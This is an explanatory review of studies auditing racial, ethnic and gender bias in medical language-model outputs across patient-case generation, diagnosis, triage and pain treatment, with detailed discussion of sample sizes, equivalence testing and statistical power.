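All four models gave false information about skin thickness, but none claimed that white people have larger brains. GPT-4 correctly said in all five runs that pain threshold does not differ by race, while some of Claude's answers gave a biological explanation for the supposed difference. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have corrected claims that are widely known to be sensitive, but they could not check this because the companies do not publish their training details.

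The five runs showed that a model could answer the same question well in one run and badly in another. But five runs are too few to measure how often a model answers badly. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, about one in three five-run tests will contain no harmful answers.

When Pfohl and colleagues put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, it gave wrong answers about skin and about kidney formulas, but sound ones about lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race. At least one later model therefore still recommended the old kidney formula. All of these models date from 2023, so the results do not show whether the chatbots of late 2026 recommend it.

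### Invented patients

Language models can write the patient cases that medical students learn from. In *Coding Inequity*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 to invent patients with 18 diseases. They ran ten versions of the request five times each, which gave 50 patients per disease, and compared the patients' race and gender with American prevalence estimates. Of the 50 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 49 were Black women. GPT-4 generally invented too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for diseases that people associate with these groups, such as hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

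Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might be expected to do better. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two such models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers generated 36,000 patients and subtracted each group's share of real cases of a disease from its share among the invented patients. The table compares the two models' results with GPT-4's.

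| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients per disease | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Median excess of Black patients across the 18 diseases, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Diseases in which at least one race was more than 20 points off | 12 | 14 | 16 |

With 1,000 patients per disease, random variation cannot explain errors this large. The comparison with GPT-4 is less certain, because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier study and did not run the model again. Their own requests specified American patients, which should have brought the results closer to the American figures.

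DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests how the exaggeration arises. Docking and colleagues read its reasoning for 20 cases and found that the model identified which group a disease was "more prevalent in" and chose a matching patient, without citing percentages. Suppose 40% of people with a disease are Black and no other group has a larger share. A model that always picks the most typical patient will make all of them Black. A realistic set would have a Black patient in about four cases out of ten, but in a new conversation the model has no record of the patients it invented before. Each case may be reasonable by itself even though the whole set misleads the students who learn from it.

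Chatbots do not always over-represent Black and Hispanic people among the patients they invent. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, a 2024 study of three chatbots, found no such over-representation in cancer cases. But ChatGPT and Gemini were more likely to associate Black and Hispanic patients with substance abuse than white or Asian patients, so invented cases can contain stereotypes even when their racial mix is right.

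Chinese models make different errors. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan to invent patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or hepatitis B, and obtained 8,289 usable cases. They compared the share of ethnic minorities, meaning people who are not Han Chinese, with national surveys. Minorities make up 7.5% of people with diabetes in China, but they made up 20.2% of Qwen's diabetes patients, 2.1% of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's. These three figures average 7.4%. When Liu and colleagues pooled the models, they found no significant ethnic bias for diabetes because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

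### When a racial difference reflects prevalence

Some diseases are more common in some groups, so a model that mentions race is not always stereotyping. But to diagnose a Black patient, a doctor needs to know the chance that a Black patient has the disease, which can be tiny even when a large share of the people with that disease are Black.

Black women made up 49 of every 50 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented, but they are about 7% of the American population. If real cases followed that pattern, a Black woman's risk would be about 650 times everyone else's. Black Americans do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but in population studies it is only a few times higher. A student who learned from GPT-4's patients would greatly overestimate the difference.

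Bayes' rule gives the proper weight of a real difference in prevalence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a disease affects 3 in 10,000 people in one group and 1 in 10,000 in another, and a patient's symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 100. The chance of disease is then about 2.9% in the first group and 1.0% in the second. A doctor could reasonably consider the disease a little sooner in the first group, but 97% of the patients in that group with these symptoms have something else. If a test with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 then comes back positive, the chances rise to about 97% and 91%, and race makes little difference to the diagnosis.

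A difference in a model's output between groups is justified if real rates differ among patients with the same known facts, and if the model doesn't exaggerate that difference. Like other identity words, race often stands in for another fact, such as ancestry, poverty or exposure to an infection. If the record already contains that fact and the output still changes with race, the change probably reflects a stereotype.

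Recorded prevalence can also be wrong. American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients considerably more often than in white patients, and researchers attribute part of that gap to misdiagnosis. A model that matched the recorded rates would reproduce the clinicians' errors.

### The same symptoms, a different diagnosis

Zack and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's diagnoses changed with race. They used 19 teaching cases for which experts had ranked the likely diagnoses, choosing cases in which race and gender should not affect the ranking. They ran each version of each case 25 times and compared the ranks with a statistical test that accounted for random variation. Race significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in six of the 19 cases.

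The clearest example was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, whose correct diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis, a common viral illness. GPT-4 ranked it first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men, 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men. In the other runs it put gonorrhoea of the throat first. Prevalence cannot explain this pattern, because American surveillance data show lower rates of gonorrhoea among Asian people than among white people. Across the 19 cases, GPT-4 was also less likely to recommend advanced scans for Black patients than for white ones. It made fewer specialist referrals for Black and Hispanic patients, but those differences were not statistically significant.

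*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* varied the stated race of 200 patients and had GPT-3.5, an older model, write reports on them. The diagnoses differed substantially by race in 21 reports. The model also invented details, such as a safari in South Africa for Black male patients.

Other studies of the same generation found little or no racial bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial bias. In one of them, Ito and colleagues found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. This is compatible with Zack and colleagues' result, because a model can do worse for one group in some cases and better in others and still be equally accurate overall for each group.

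Liu and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they gave the same 19 cases to the three Chinese models. The patient's ethnicity significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in seven cases, but no group consistently did worse. Each comparison within a case used about 1,200 answers per side, so even very small differences could be statistically significant. Among diagnoses whose rank changed significantly with ethnicity, the average change was about a third of a place, which would rarely affect care.

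The models did refer minority patients to other hospitals 1.1 percentage points more often than Han patients. Liu and colleagues see such referrals as a possible refusal to treat. The gap between uninsured and insured patients was four times as large, at 4.5 points. Recommendations for advanced scans did not differ significantly, unlike in the GPT-4 study.

### Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment

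Psychiatric diagnosis relies heavily on a clinician's judgment of what a patient says and does, so it may be more open to bias. Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, wrote ten cases covering five diagnoses. They gave each case to four models with race unstated, with race implied, and with the patient explicitly described as African American. The models were ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and NewMes-15, a medical model that runs on a local computer, according to Thompson (2025), in *AI Displays Racial Bias Evaluating Mental Health Cases*, and the study's abstract.

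Two psychologists compared the answers and scored them for bias from 0 to 3. They judged that the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American. Diagnoses changed less, perhaps partly because written criteria constrain them more tightly than they constrain treatment plans. Lutton (2025) reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that NewMes-15 had the most biased answers and Gemini the least, and that bias was most common in the schizophrenia cases.

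This is weak evidence of an effect of race. The psychologists scored 120 answers, one for each combination of ten cases, three versions and four models, so the study cannot show how much a treatment plan would have changed if the researchers had sent the same case twice. It also had no white comparison patient, so the effect of being African American cannot be separated from the effect of having any racial label. The finding of little bias in diagnosis is not quite a null result, because *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that most diagnostic scores were 1.5 or below, and 1.5 is halfway up the scale.

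### Which child is more likely to become obese

*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots with much newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Thinking, through their public websites, as a parent would use them. Each question on race described two ten-year-olds, one white and one Black, Asian or Hispanic, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. In one version both children were healthy, and in the other both had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep or two obese parents.

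When both children had the risk factor, the models chose the Black child over the white child in 29 of 42 comparisons, and the Hispanic child over the white child in 33 of 42. DeepSeek and Gemini chose the Black or Hispanic child every time. ChatGPT chose the Hispanic child once, never chose the Black child, and otherwise rated the risks as equal. The models disagreed most about Asian children. Income had a more consistent effect than race, since the models chose the poorer child in 40 of 42 comparisons.

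American surveys find more obesity among Black and Hispanic children than among white children. Whether that justifies the models' choice depends on what "all other conditions are equal" covers. If it covers family income, diet, neighbourhood and everything else that causes the gap, the children have the same risk and "equal" is the right answer. If it covers only the facts in the question, the children's other circumstances may still differ on average, so the survey figures are some evidence about their risk. The choice is harder to defend when the question is about inherited risk and both children have two obese parents. On that question, every model except ChatGPT chose the minority child in all three racial comparisons.

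ChatGPT's answers may reflect sound reasoning or a trained reluctance to discuss race. It answered "equal" in 64% of all comparisons, including those unrelated to race, and never mentioned group differences in its 18 answers to general questions about childhood obesity. Both results suggest reluctance. Asking directly for obesity rates by race would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that reasons well should give the figures and still rate two otherwise identical children as equal.

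Wang and colleagues asked every question three times. They measured consistency for the quality of the general answers, and in most models repeated answers on one topic varied as much as answers on different topics. For the comparisons of children, they used the majority answer, which reduces random variation but does not measure it. They report that all seven models agreed on eight of 36 comparisons, but their detailed results support at most five of those eight. In one of the eight, which compared a Black and a white child, ChatGPT answered "equal".

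None of the seven models used stigmatising language in the general answers, so all of them would have passed a check of wording alone, including the two that always rated the Black child's risk as higher.

### Who gets seen first

In the studies above, a changed answer shows that race had an effect, but not always which answer was better for the patient. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided this problem by using real patients' outcomes. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes how they used emergency records from two American hospital systems to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked the models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail and asked again. A change did harm if it moved the patient who later got worse down the queue.

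In 221,556 tests of AI triage tools, a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use harmfully changed patients' priority, but race did not. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) compares the models' errors to the stigmas that affect human assessments. An audit of race alone would have missed these errors. The result on race covers only harmful changes. If a label such as "Black" moved a very sick patient up the queue, the model would have responded to race without harming that patient.

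A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, also found no detectable effect of race on how urgent it rated cases, although it often rated real emergencies as less urgent than they were. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, used 60 cases written by clinicians, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. They varied race and three other factors in every combination, which gave 960 answers. They collected only one answer per combination, so the test does not measure how often ChatGPT Health would give different advice when given the same case again. But half of the answers were for each race, so this random variation should largely average out.

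Another 2026 study points the other way. For *Disparity Laundering*, Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang tested 20 teams of AI models, combining five open models with four ways of exchanging messages. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that the teams rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three. Random variation would not produce such a one-sided result, but the count shows only the direction of the shift, which could be small in each run. The runs also reused the same five models, so they are not 60 independent results. In SmarterArticles' example, the comparison patient has no stated race, so part of the shift may come from stating any race at all.

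This result is compatible with the UT Southwestern study, since higher urgency for Black patients would not usually push a sick Black patient down the queue. It also fits the large 2025 audit by Omar and colleagues, which, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, found that models sent patients labelled as Black to urgent care more often. Higher urgency can still do harm, because it can lead to unnecessary tests and, when an emergency department is full, makes another patient wait longer.

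The direction of the racial differences also depends on the model. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* compared average triage urgency ratings in seven models released by early 2025, where a lower number means more urgent. Llama 3.1 rated American Indian men the most urgent group, while Claude 3 Haiku rated them the least urgent. The size of the differences varied too. Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black men an average of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10, a difference of 0.39, while o3-mini's averages for Black, Asian and American Indian men were within 0.03 of each other.

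The form of the question may explain some of the conflict. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found racial bias when models had to choose between patients, and concludes that such choices reveal more than rating patients one at a time. But the UT Southwestern researchers also made models choose between two patients and found no harmful effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no harmful effect in rankings when only names signalled race.

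A model may still respond to a patient's background after being told to ignore it. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on children's emergency cases. They told the models to disregard race, insurance, housing and similar details, then added one such detail at a time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, still changed the urgency level it assigned in 16.0% of cases. Larger models and models with medical training were not consistently more stable. The researchers turned off random word selection, so little of this change should be due to chance. But the 16.0% combines race with many other details, including the time of arrival and how crowded the department was, and every comparison was with a record that gave no such detail.

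## Race and sex in pain treatment

Racial bias copied from doctors should be easiest to find in a language model's answers about pain. No scan or blood test measures pain, so clinicians judge it from what patients say and do, and prejudice can change that judgment. Racial disparities in pain treatment are well documented and persist. AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, reports that among American breast cancer patients in community clinics, white patients waited a median of 65 days for their first pain medication and Black patients 80 days. A model that had learned this pattern would rate Black patients' pain lower or offer them weaker drugs.

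In 2021, GPT-3's answers about pain treatment slightly disadvantaged some patients by race or sex. Most audits of newer models have found no such disadvantage, but some of these audits were too small to detect one.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Several later audits take their vignettes from *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021). A clinician wrote its 55 cases, which cover five kinds of pain, such as cancer pain and pain after surgery. In 50 of them, the patient should get an opioid. Each case ends with a question about whether to prescribe the opioid and, if so, at a low or a high dose. The clinician designed the cases so that either dose is acceptable.

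The team gave each of the 50 cases eight identities (four races and two genders), using both a label and a matching first name. GPT-2 and GPT-3 calculate a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers read the probability of "No" directly instead of counting answers. GPT-3's average probability of refusing the drug ranged from 24.8% for white men to 26.6% for Black women. Of the 28 comparisons between groups, 13 remained significant after correction. GPT-2 showed a different pattern, which mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

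Logé and colleagues describe GPT-3 as 7% more likely to refuse pain relief to Black women than to white men, a relative difference that amounts to only 1.8 percentage points. The kind of pain mattered more, with average refusal probabilities of 22.4% for chronic cancer pain and 29.1% for acute pain from other causes. The probability of refusal stayed below 50% for every prompt, so at temperature 0 GPT-3 would have recommended the drug to every patient, and an audit that counted those answers would have found no disparity.

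### GPT-4, Gemini and 40 real cases

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, tested eight later models on the Q-Pain cases, including GPT-4 and two medical models, Palmyra-Med and Meditron. Their overall tests found no significant difference between groups in any model. Pairwise comparisons found a few significant differences, but in conflicting directions. Palmyra-Med favoured Hispanic women with chronic cancer pain, Meditron gave them less pain medication for three other kinds of pain, and GPT-4 favoured them after surgery. These results are weak because comparing every pair of groups across eight models and five kinds of pain takes 1,120 tests, and the researchers report no correction for running so many. Differences between models were far larger than differences between groups. After surgery, PaLM-2 refused pain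 medication to over 70% of patients and GPT-4 to 2%.

*Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, September 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases of back pain, headache and similar complaints. According to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, the team removed each patient's race and sex and inserted every combination of six racial groups and two sexes, which made 480 versions. The models rated the pain and proposed a treatment for each version. Neither race nor sex had a detectable effect on the pain ratings or on which opioid the models recommended, how early they recommended it, or at what dose.

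Here too the models differed from each other. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's, although GPT-4 more often called the pain severe. (The wording of the study's abstract reverses the second point, but the odds ratio given there, 0.57, agrees with the hospital's account.)

The study was too small to support its two lead researchers' claims that the results were reassuring and that models could help address bias in health care. Each racial group had 80 answers per model. If a model recommends a strong opioid to about a third of patients, a simple comparison of two groups of 80 reliably detects only gaps of about 21 percentage points or more. When humans treated broken limbs, the gap in painkillers was 17 points. Comparing versions of the same case would be more sensitive, but Young and Matthews, who were not part of the team, note that the study doesn't estimate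 the smallest difference it could have detected.

### The November 2026 audit

Young and Matthews ran two studies. The first tested four open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The largest had about 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The six patient cases included a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a sickle cell crisis. Claude drafted the cases and Young edited them, but no clinician reviewed them. Each patient appeared under eight identities, either with a label such as "Black woman" or with only a name. The model had to return a pain score from 0 to 10, one of four classes of painkiller and a one-sentence explanation.

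In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two models returned exactly that number every time, and the other two did so in 61% and 83% of responses. Bias can't be measured from copied ratings, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

The largest average difference in pain scores between a white man and any other identity in the same case was 0.10 points when labels gave the identity and 0.12 when names implied it. No difference in pain scores or opioid decisions remained significant after correction. With labels, the decision of Google's Gemma 3 on strong opioids differed in 17.9% of pairs of runs with the same case and identity, and in 19.3% of pairs where the identity changed.

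When given names, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of the gap came from one of the audit's two white male names, Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have concluded that the model generally rates white men's pain lower than other groups'. They did not formally test the difference between the two names.

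Study 2 used the same six cases and the 50 Q-Pain cases that call for an opioid. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open-weight model from October 2026. Seventeen of the configurations answered the Q-Pain cases.

The researchers made 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another identity. Twenty-five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 69 that chance could produce. None remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study.

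A more lenient analysis corrected for multiple comparisons only across the seven identities within each configuration, cue and outcome. Six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients on Q-Pain cases with explicit labels. DeepSeek rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than white men's, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, it also offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often. Beam and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B each gave Black women higher pain scores.

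Chance could produce about six such differences. The Q-Pain results contain 102 sets of seven comparisons, so about five sets could contain a false alarm, and the six differences come from five sets. But all six favour Black patients, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

As in the earlier audits, the choice of model affected recommendations much more than the patient's identity did. With labels, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose for the white male patient in 6% of responses, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. A more precise copy of Gemma 3 on a company's servers recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the compressed copy on the researchers' computer, although the software and prompt format also differed. These gaps could create a racial disparity if hospitals that serve different populations use different models.

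### No detected difference and no difference

A non-significant result can mean that a model treats two groups alike, or that the study was too imprecise to tell. Equivalence testing distinguishes the two. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and calculate a 90% uncertainty interval for the difference between the groups. They call the groups equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, each with a 5% chance of error, that check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction.

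Young and Matthews set the equivalence margin for pain scores at 1 point, half the change that pain researchers usually consider clinically important. By this standard, every difference in pain scores in both studies was equivalent to zero. A difference can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. With reasoning off, DeepSeek gave Black men an extra 0.15 points, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23, which excludes zero but lies far inside the margin.

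Study 1 found neither a significant difference in opioid decisions between groups nor equivalence within its margin of 10 percentage points. With only six cases, the 95% intervals reached as far as −25 and +20 points. The data were therefore compatible with equal treatment, but also with a model that gives strong opioids to 20 fewer patients in every 100 of one group, which is a larger gap than the 17 points in the human study of broken limbs.

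The 50 Q-Pain cases gave more precise results. For each outcome, the table shows how many of the 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a wide margin and within a narrow one, and how wide the margin must be to include them all.

| Outcome | Wide margin | Narrow margin | Margin that includes all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain score | 238 within 1 point | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
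| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

For these cases, the audit can barely rule out a 17-point gap in every comparison, and a gap half that size remains possible in at least one.

### What the audit could have missed

The pain scores are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear, because they were partly insensitive to anything except the diagnosis. In Study 1, Llama 3.2 gave each case one fixed score, regardless of who the patient was or how often the researchers asked. In the Q-Pain results, the case accounted for at least 79% of the variation in every configuration's scores. A model could give every patient with a broken leg a pain score of 8 and still be biased in its choice of drug.

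The Q-Pain cases also leave little doubt about whether to treat, since the expected answer is always to offer the opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations offered it to the white man at least 95% of the time. A slight bias might never change such a clear decision, but it could matter in a case on which doctors disagree.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, used cases with more room for judgment and did find differences. They gave ten models 1,000 vignettes, each in 34 versions. When the patient had no identity label, the models recommended opioids in about 38% of non-cancer cases. This rose to 41% when the patient was Black and homeless, and fell to 36% when the patient had a low income.

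The odds ratio for Black homeless patients was 1.73, which sounds larger than a 3-point rise. It comes from an analysis that accounts for differences between cases and models. If most cases get the same answer whatever the label, a large change in the odds for the few cases where the answer varies moves the overall share only slightly. Homelessness accounted for most of the effect, since the odds ratio was 1.61 for white homeless patients and 1.64 for homeless patients whose race was not given.

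This direction is the opposite of the human disparity, as in Young and Matthews' few positive results, but more opioids are not always better care. The models Omar and colleagues tested recommended opioids more often for homeless patients, while also rating them as more likely to misuse drugs. Pain scores in that study were almost identical across groups, but every vignette included the patient's own pain rating, so the models may have copied it, as models did in Young and Matthews' pilot.

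The forced answer format also limits the audit. Young and Matthews used one prompt wording, with no conversation or patient record, and allowed a single sentence of explanation. They stored those sentences but did not analyse them. If a model recommended the same drug for two patients but described only one of them as possibly seeking drugs, Young and Matthews would count the answers as identical.

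The choice of models also limits the result. The panel included open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but many models were small enough to run on a workstation, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products were cheaper models from 2025. The panel left out those companies' most capable models, which may behave differently.

Neither study was preregistered, and Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing Study 1's results. This would damage a positive finding more than an equivalence result, for which the main danger is choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results. Young and Matthews added the equivalence tests to Study 1 only after a review of their first draft, but they reduced this danger in Study 2 by reporting several margins.

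The evidence on sex is thinner. GPT-3's average probability of refusing treatment was 26.1% for women and 25.2% for men. In Young and Matthews' audit, women's pain scores were higher than men's in some configurations and lower in others. Liu and colleagues gave two cases to three Chinese models, and in both cases the models agreed slightly more with statements about pain treatment when the patient was male. Average agreement scores were 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women in one case, and 3.24 and 3.07 in the other. Both gaps were much smaller than the usual spread of the answers.

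### Why the disparity did not appear

Young and Matthews think training on human preferences has probably removed the most direct form of this bias, at least in short tasks with clear identity cues. The slight advantage for Black patients fits that idea, since developers train models to respond carefully to a stated race. When labels indicated race, Black patients' average pain scores were higher than white patients' in 15 of 17 configurations, by a median of 0.03 points. When names indicated race, they were higher in 12 of 17, by a median of 0.02 points.

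If this training only taught models to be careful with labels, names should have brought the old bias back. Young and Matthews predicted this, but the bias did not return. However, they did not check whether the models connected the names with a race, and Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 usually did not make that connection. This weakens the result with names as evidence against a hidden bias.

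An easy task could explain the equal pain scores and the nearly universal offers of opioids, but it explains the doses less well. Several configurations chose the high dose for the white man in a quarter to a half of responses, so the rate could have been higher or lower for other patients. No difference in dose remained significant after correction, although the table shows that the audit could not rule out modest differences.

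Averages can also hide a bias that appears only under certain conditions. In Deb and Rodman's test, for example, false beliefs about race were linked to lower ratings for Black patients. Young and Matthews did not measure such beliefs. Prejudiced questions can draw out bias too. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026), raters found bias in about a third of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to provoke it. One question suggested that pain is a natural part of ageing and asked whether patients over 85 with cancer pain should see a specialist. GPT-4o recommended the referral but accepted the premise about ageing.

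The audits from GPT-3 to 2026 do not prove that models have improved, because the later ones could have missed a gap as small as GPT-3's. Logé and colleagues used GPT-3's probabilities to detect a gap of 1.8 percentage points in refusals between Black women and white men, while the later audits of GPT-4, Gemini and the 2026 panel counted answers. The 40-case study could not have detected a gap that small, and Young and Matthews' audit would have missed it in many configurations. Poulain and colleagues did use probabilities, but their overall test compared whole groups of answers rather than versions of the same case, so differences between cases could have hidden a small gap. In GPT-3, the probability of refusal typically varied by about 4 points from one prompt to another, more than twice the gap Logé and colleagues found.

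Researchers can still read these probabilities in open-weight models, so they could repeat the original Q-Pain measurement on current ones to learn whether the gap has shrunk or whether newer audits just could not detect it.

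## Gender in triage, diagnosis and care summaries

The pain audits found no consistent difference between men and women. Models also rate urgency, advise patients whether to see a doctor, summarise records and suggest diagnoses, and in some of these tasks they handle the same case differently when the patient is a woman. Most of the differences are small, and several studies show only that changing the patient's gender changes the answer, not that the answers are worse for either gender.

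Some differences between a model's answers for men and women are medically sound. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, is a possible diagnosis for a pregnant woman with high blood pressure but not for a man. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven older models invented patients with 20 diseases, and the sex ratio was wrong for most of the diseases but right for pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer. Other differences come from stereotypes and have no basis in the case, as when a summary describes a man as unable to go out but a woman with the same record as able to manage. Differences in answers about chest pain are harder to classify, because men's average risk is higher but a patient's sex is weak evidence of what is wrong with that patient.

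### Triage

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for bias in nurses' decisions. They trained it on half of 144,888 adult emergency admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the urgency level the nurse had recorded. It matched the nurses' levels about as closely as clinicians match each other in published studies.

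A second model then rewrote the other half of the records with each patient's gender swapped. The team had already removed sex-specific conditions such as pregnancy, because the swapped versions would have made no sense. They repeated the test on 76,432 admissions to a Boston hospital, again training on half.

| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of records compared | 72,444 | 38,216 |
| Pairs in which the urgency level changed | 8.4% | 28.2% |
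| Female version less urgent | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Male version less urgent | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the changes cancel out, but a small bias in one direction remains. In Bordeaux, being female lowered a patient's urgency rating by an average of 0.011 levels on a five-level scale, equivalent to lowering about one patient in 90 by one level. The gap was largest at intermediate urgency and negligible among the most urgent patients.

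The Bordeaux difference was 1.3 points in records originally about men and 0.8 points in records originally about women. Both measure the same contrast between a female and a male version of a record, so the correct summary is their average, weighted by the number of records, not their sum of 2.1 points.

Swapping in both directions also reduces side effects of the rewriting, because an effect that pushes both groups the same way largely cancels out when the two directions are averaged. These side effects can be large. When the researchers changed only the notes and left the sex field alone, so that the two contradicted each other, the model rated patients as more urgent on balance, by 10 points for men and 12 for women.

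Men's higher average risk could explain the gap, although Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that it cannot, because both versions of a record contain the same symptoms. In the chest-pain study by Stewart and colleagues, men were roughly twice as likely as women to have a serious outcome. A nurse who knew this might reasonably see a man before a woman with the same notes, and a model trained on her decisions would learn to do the same. The Bordeaux study shows that sex affects the ratings, but not how much of the effect is unjustified.

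The gap appeared when the triage nurse was a woman and was close to zero when the nurse was a man. The researchers see this as a sign that the model learned a real pattern, since random errors would not depend on the nurse's gender. But male nurses saw only about a fifth of the patients, so the figures for them are less precise. They also trained the model only once on each set of records, and a second run might have given a slightly different gap.

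They estimate that a difference of 1.1 points across France would mean about 110,000 more low-urgency ratings for women each year. They warn against relying on this figure, because nobody has checked whether nurses at the bedside behave as the model does. They recommend having clinicians rate the original and swapped notes without knowing the patient's sex.

A model trained to imitate one hospital's nurses is a poor guide to general chatbots, which differ widely from one another. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its triage rating in 12.0% of gender-swapped pairs, mostly to the woman's disadvantage. Nemotron-3-Super did so in 43.8%, but its changes only weakly favored one gender.

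### Advice on whether to see a doctor

Patients who write to a chatbot also reveal things about themselves through spelling, punctuation and tone. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details change the advice. They made nine kinds of change to 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving the medical facts alone. Some changes imitated particular patients, such as uncertain wording for people with health anxiety and typing errors for people with limited English or little experience of computers.

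Four models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered each version three times. One of them, Llama 3 8B, then classified every answer by whether it told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a laboratory test or something similar. For part of the set, the researchers also had clinicians' answers showing which advice was right. They compared the effect of each change with the instability floor for the original message.

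The table shows how much more often the models switched to advising patients to manage at home, in percentage points above that floor.

| Change to the message | Switches to managing at home | Switches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful or dramatic language | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| All lower case | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Extra spaces | 3.6 | 3.1 |
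| Exclamation marks | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Gender markers removed | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, and swapping the patient's gender had about as large an effect as typing everything in lower case. However, the uncertainty ranges for many of these changes overlap.

These figures count only switches towards less care, so a change that only made a model more erratic would also raise them. Overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that switches towards more care offset some of the harm. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are brittle, and do not claim that any particular change will reliably reduce care.

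MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. In the study, that figure is the increase in how often advice about managing at home changed in either direction. Switches towards managing at home increased by about 5 percentage points.

After most of the changes to the messages, the models were more likely to stop recommending a clinician visit for women than for men, including for women who needed one. In several conditions, advice about managing at home was less stable for men, but the models more often gave that advice wrongly to women. When the message contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women.

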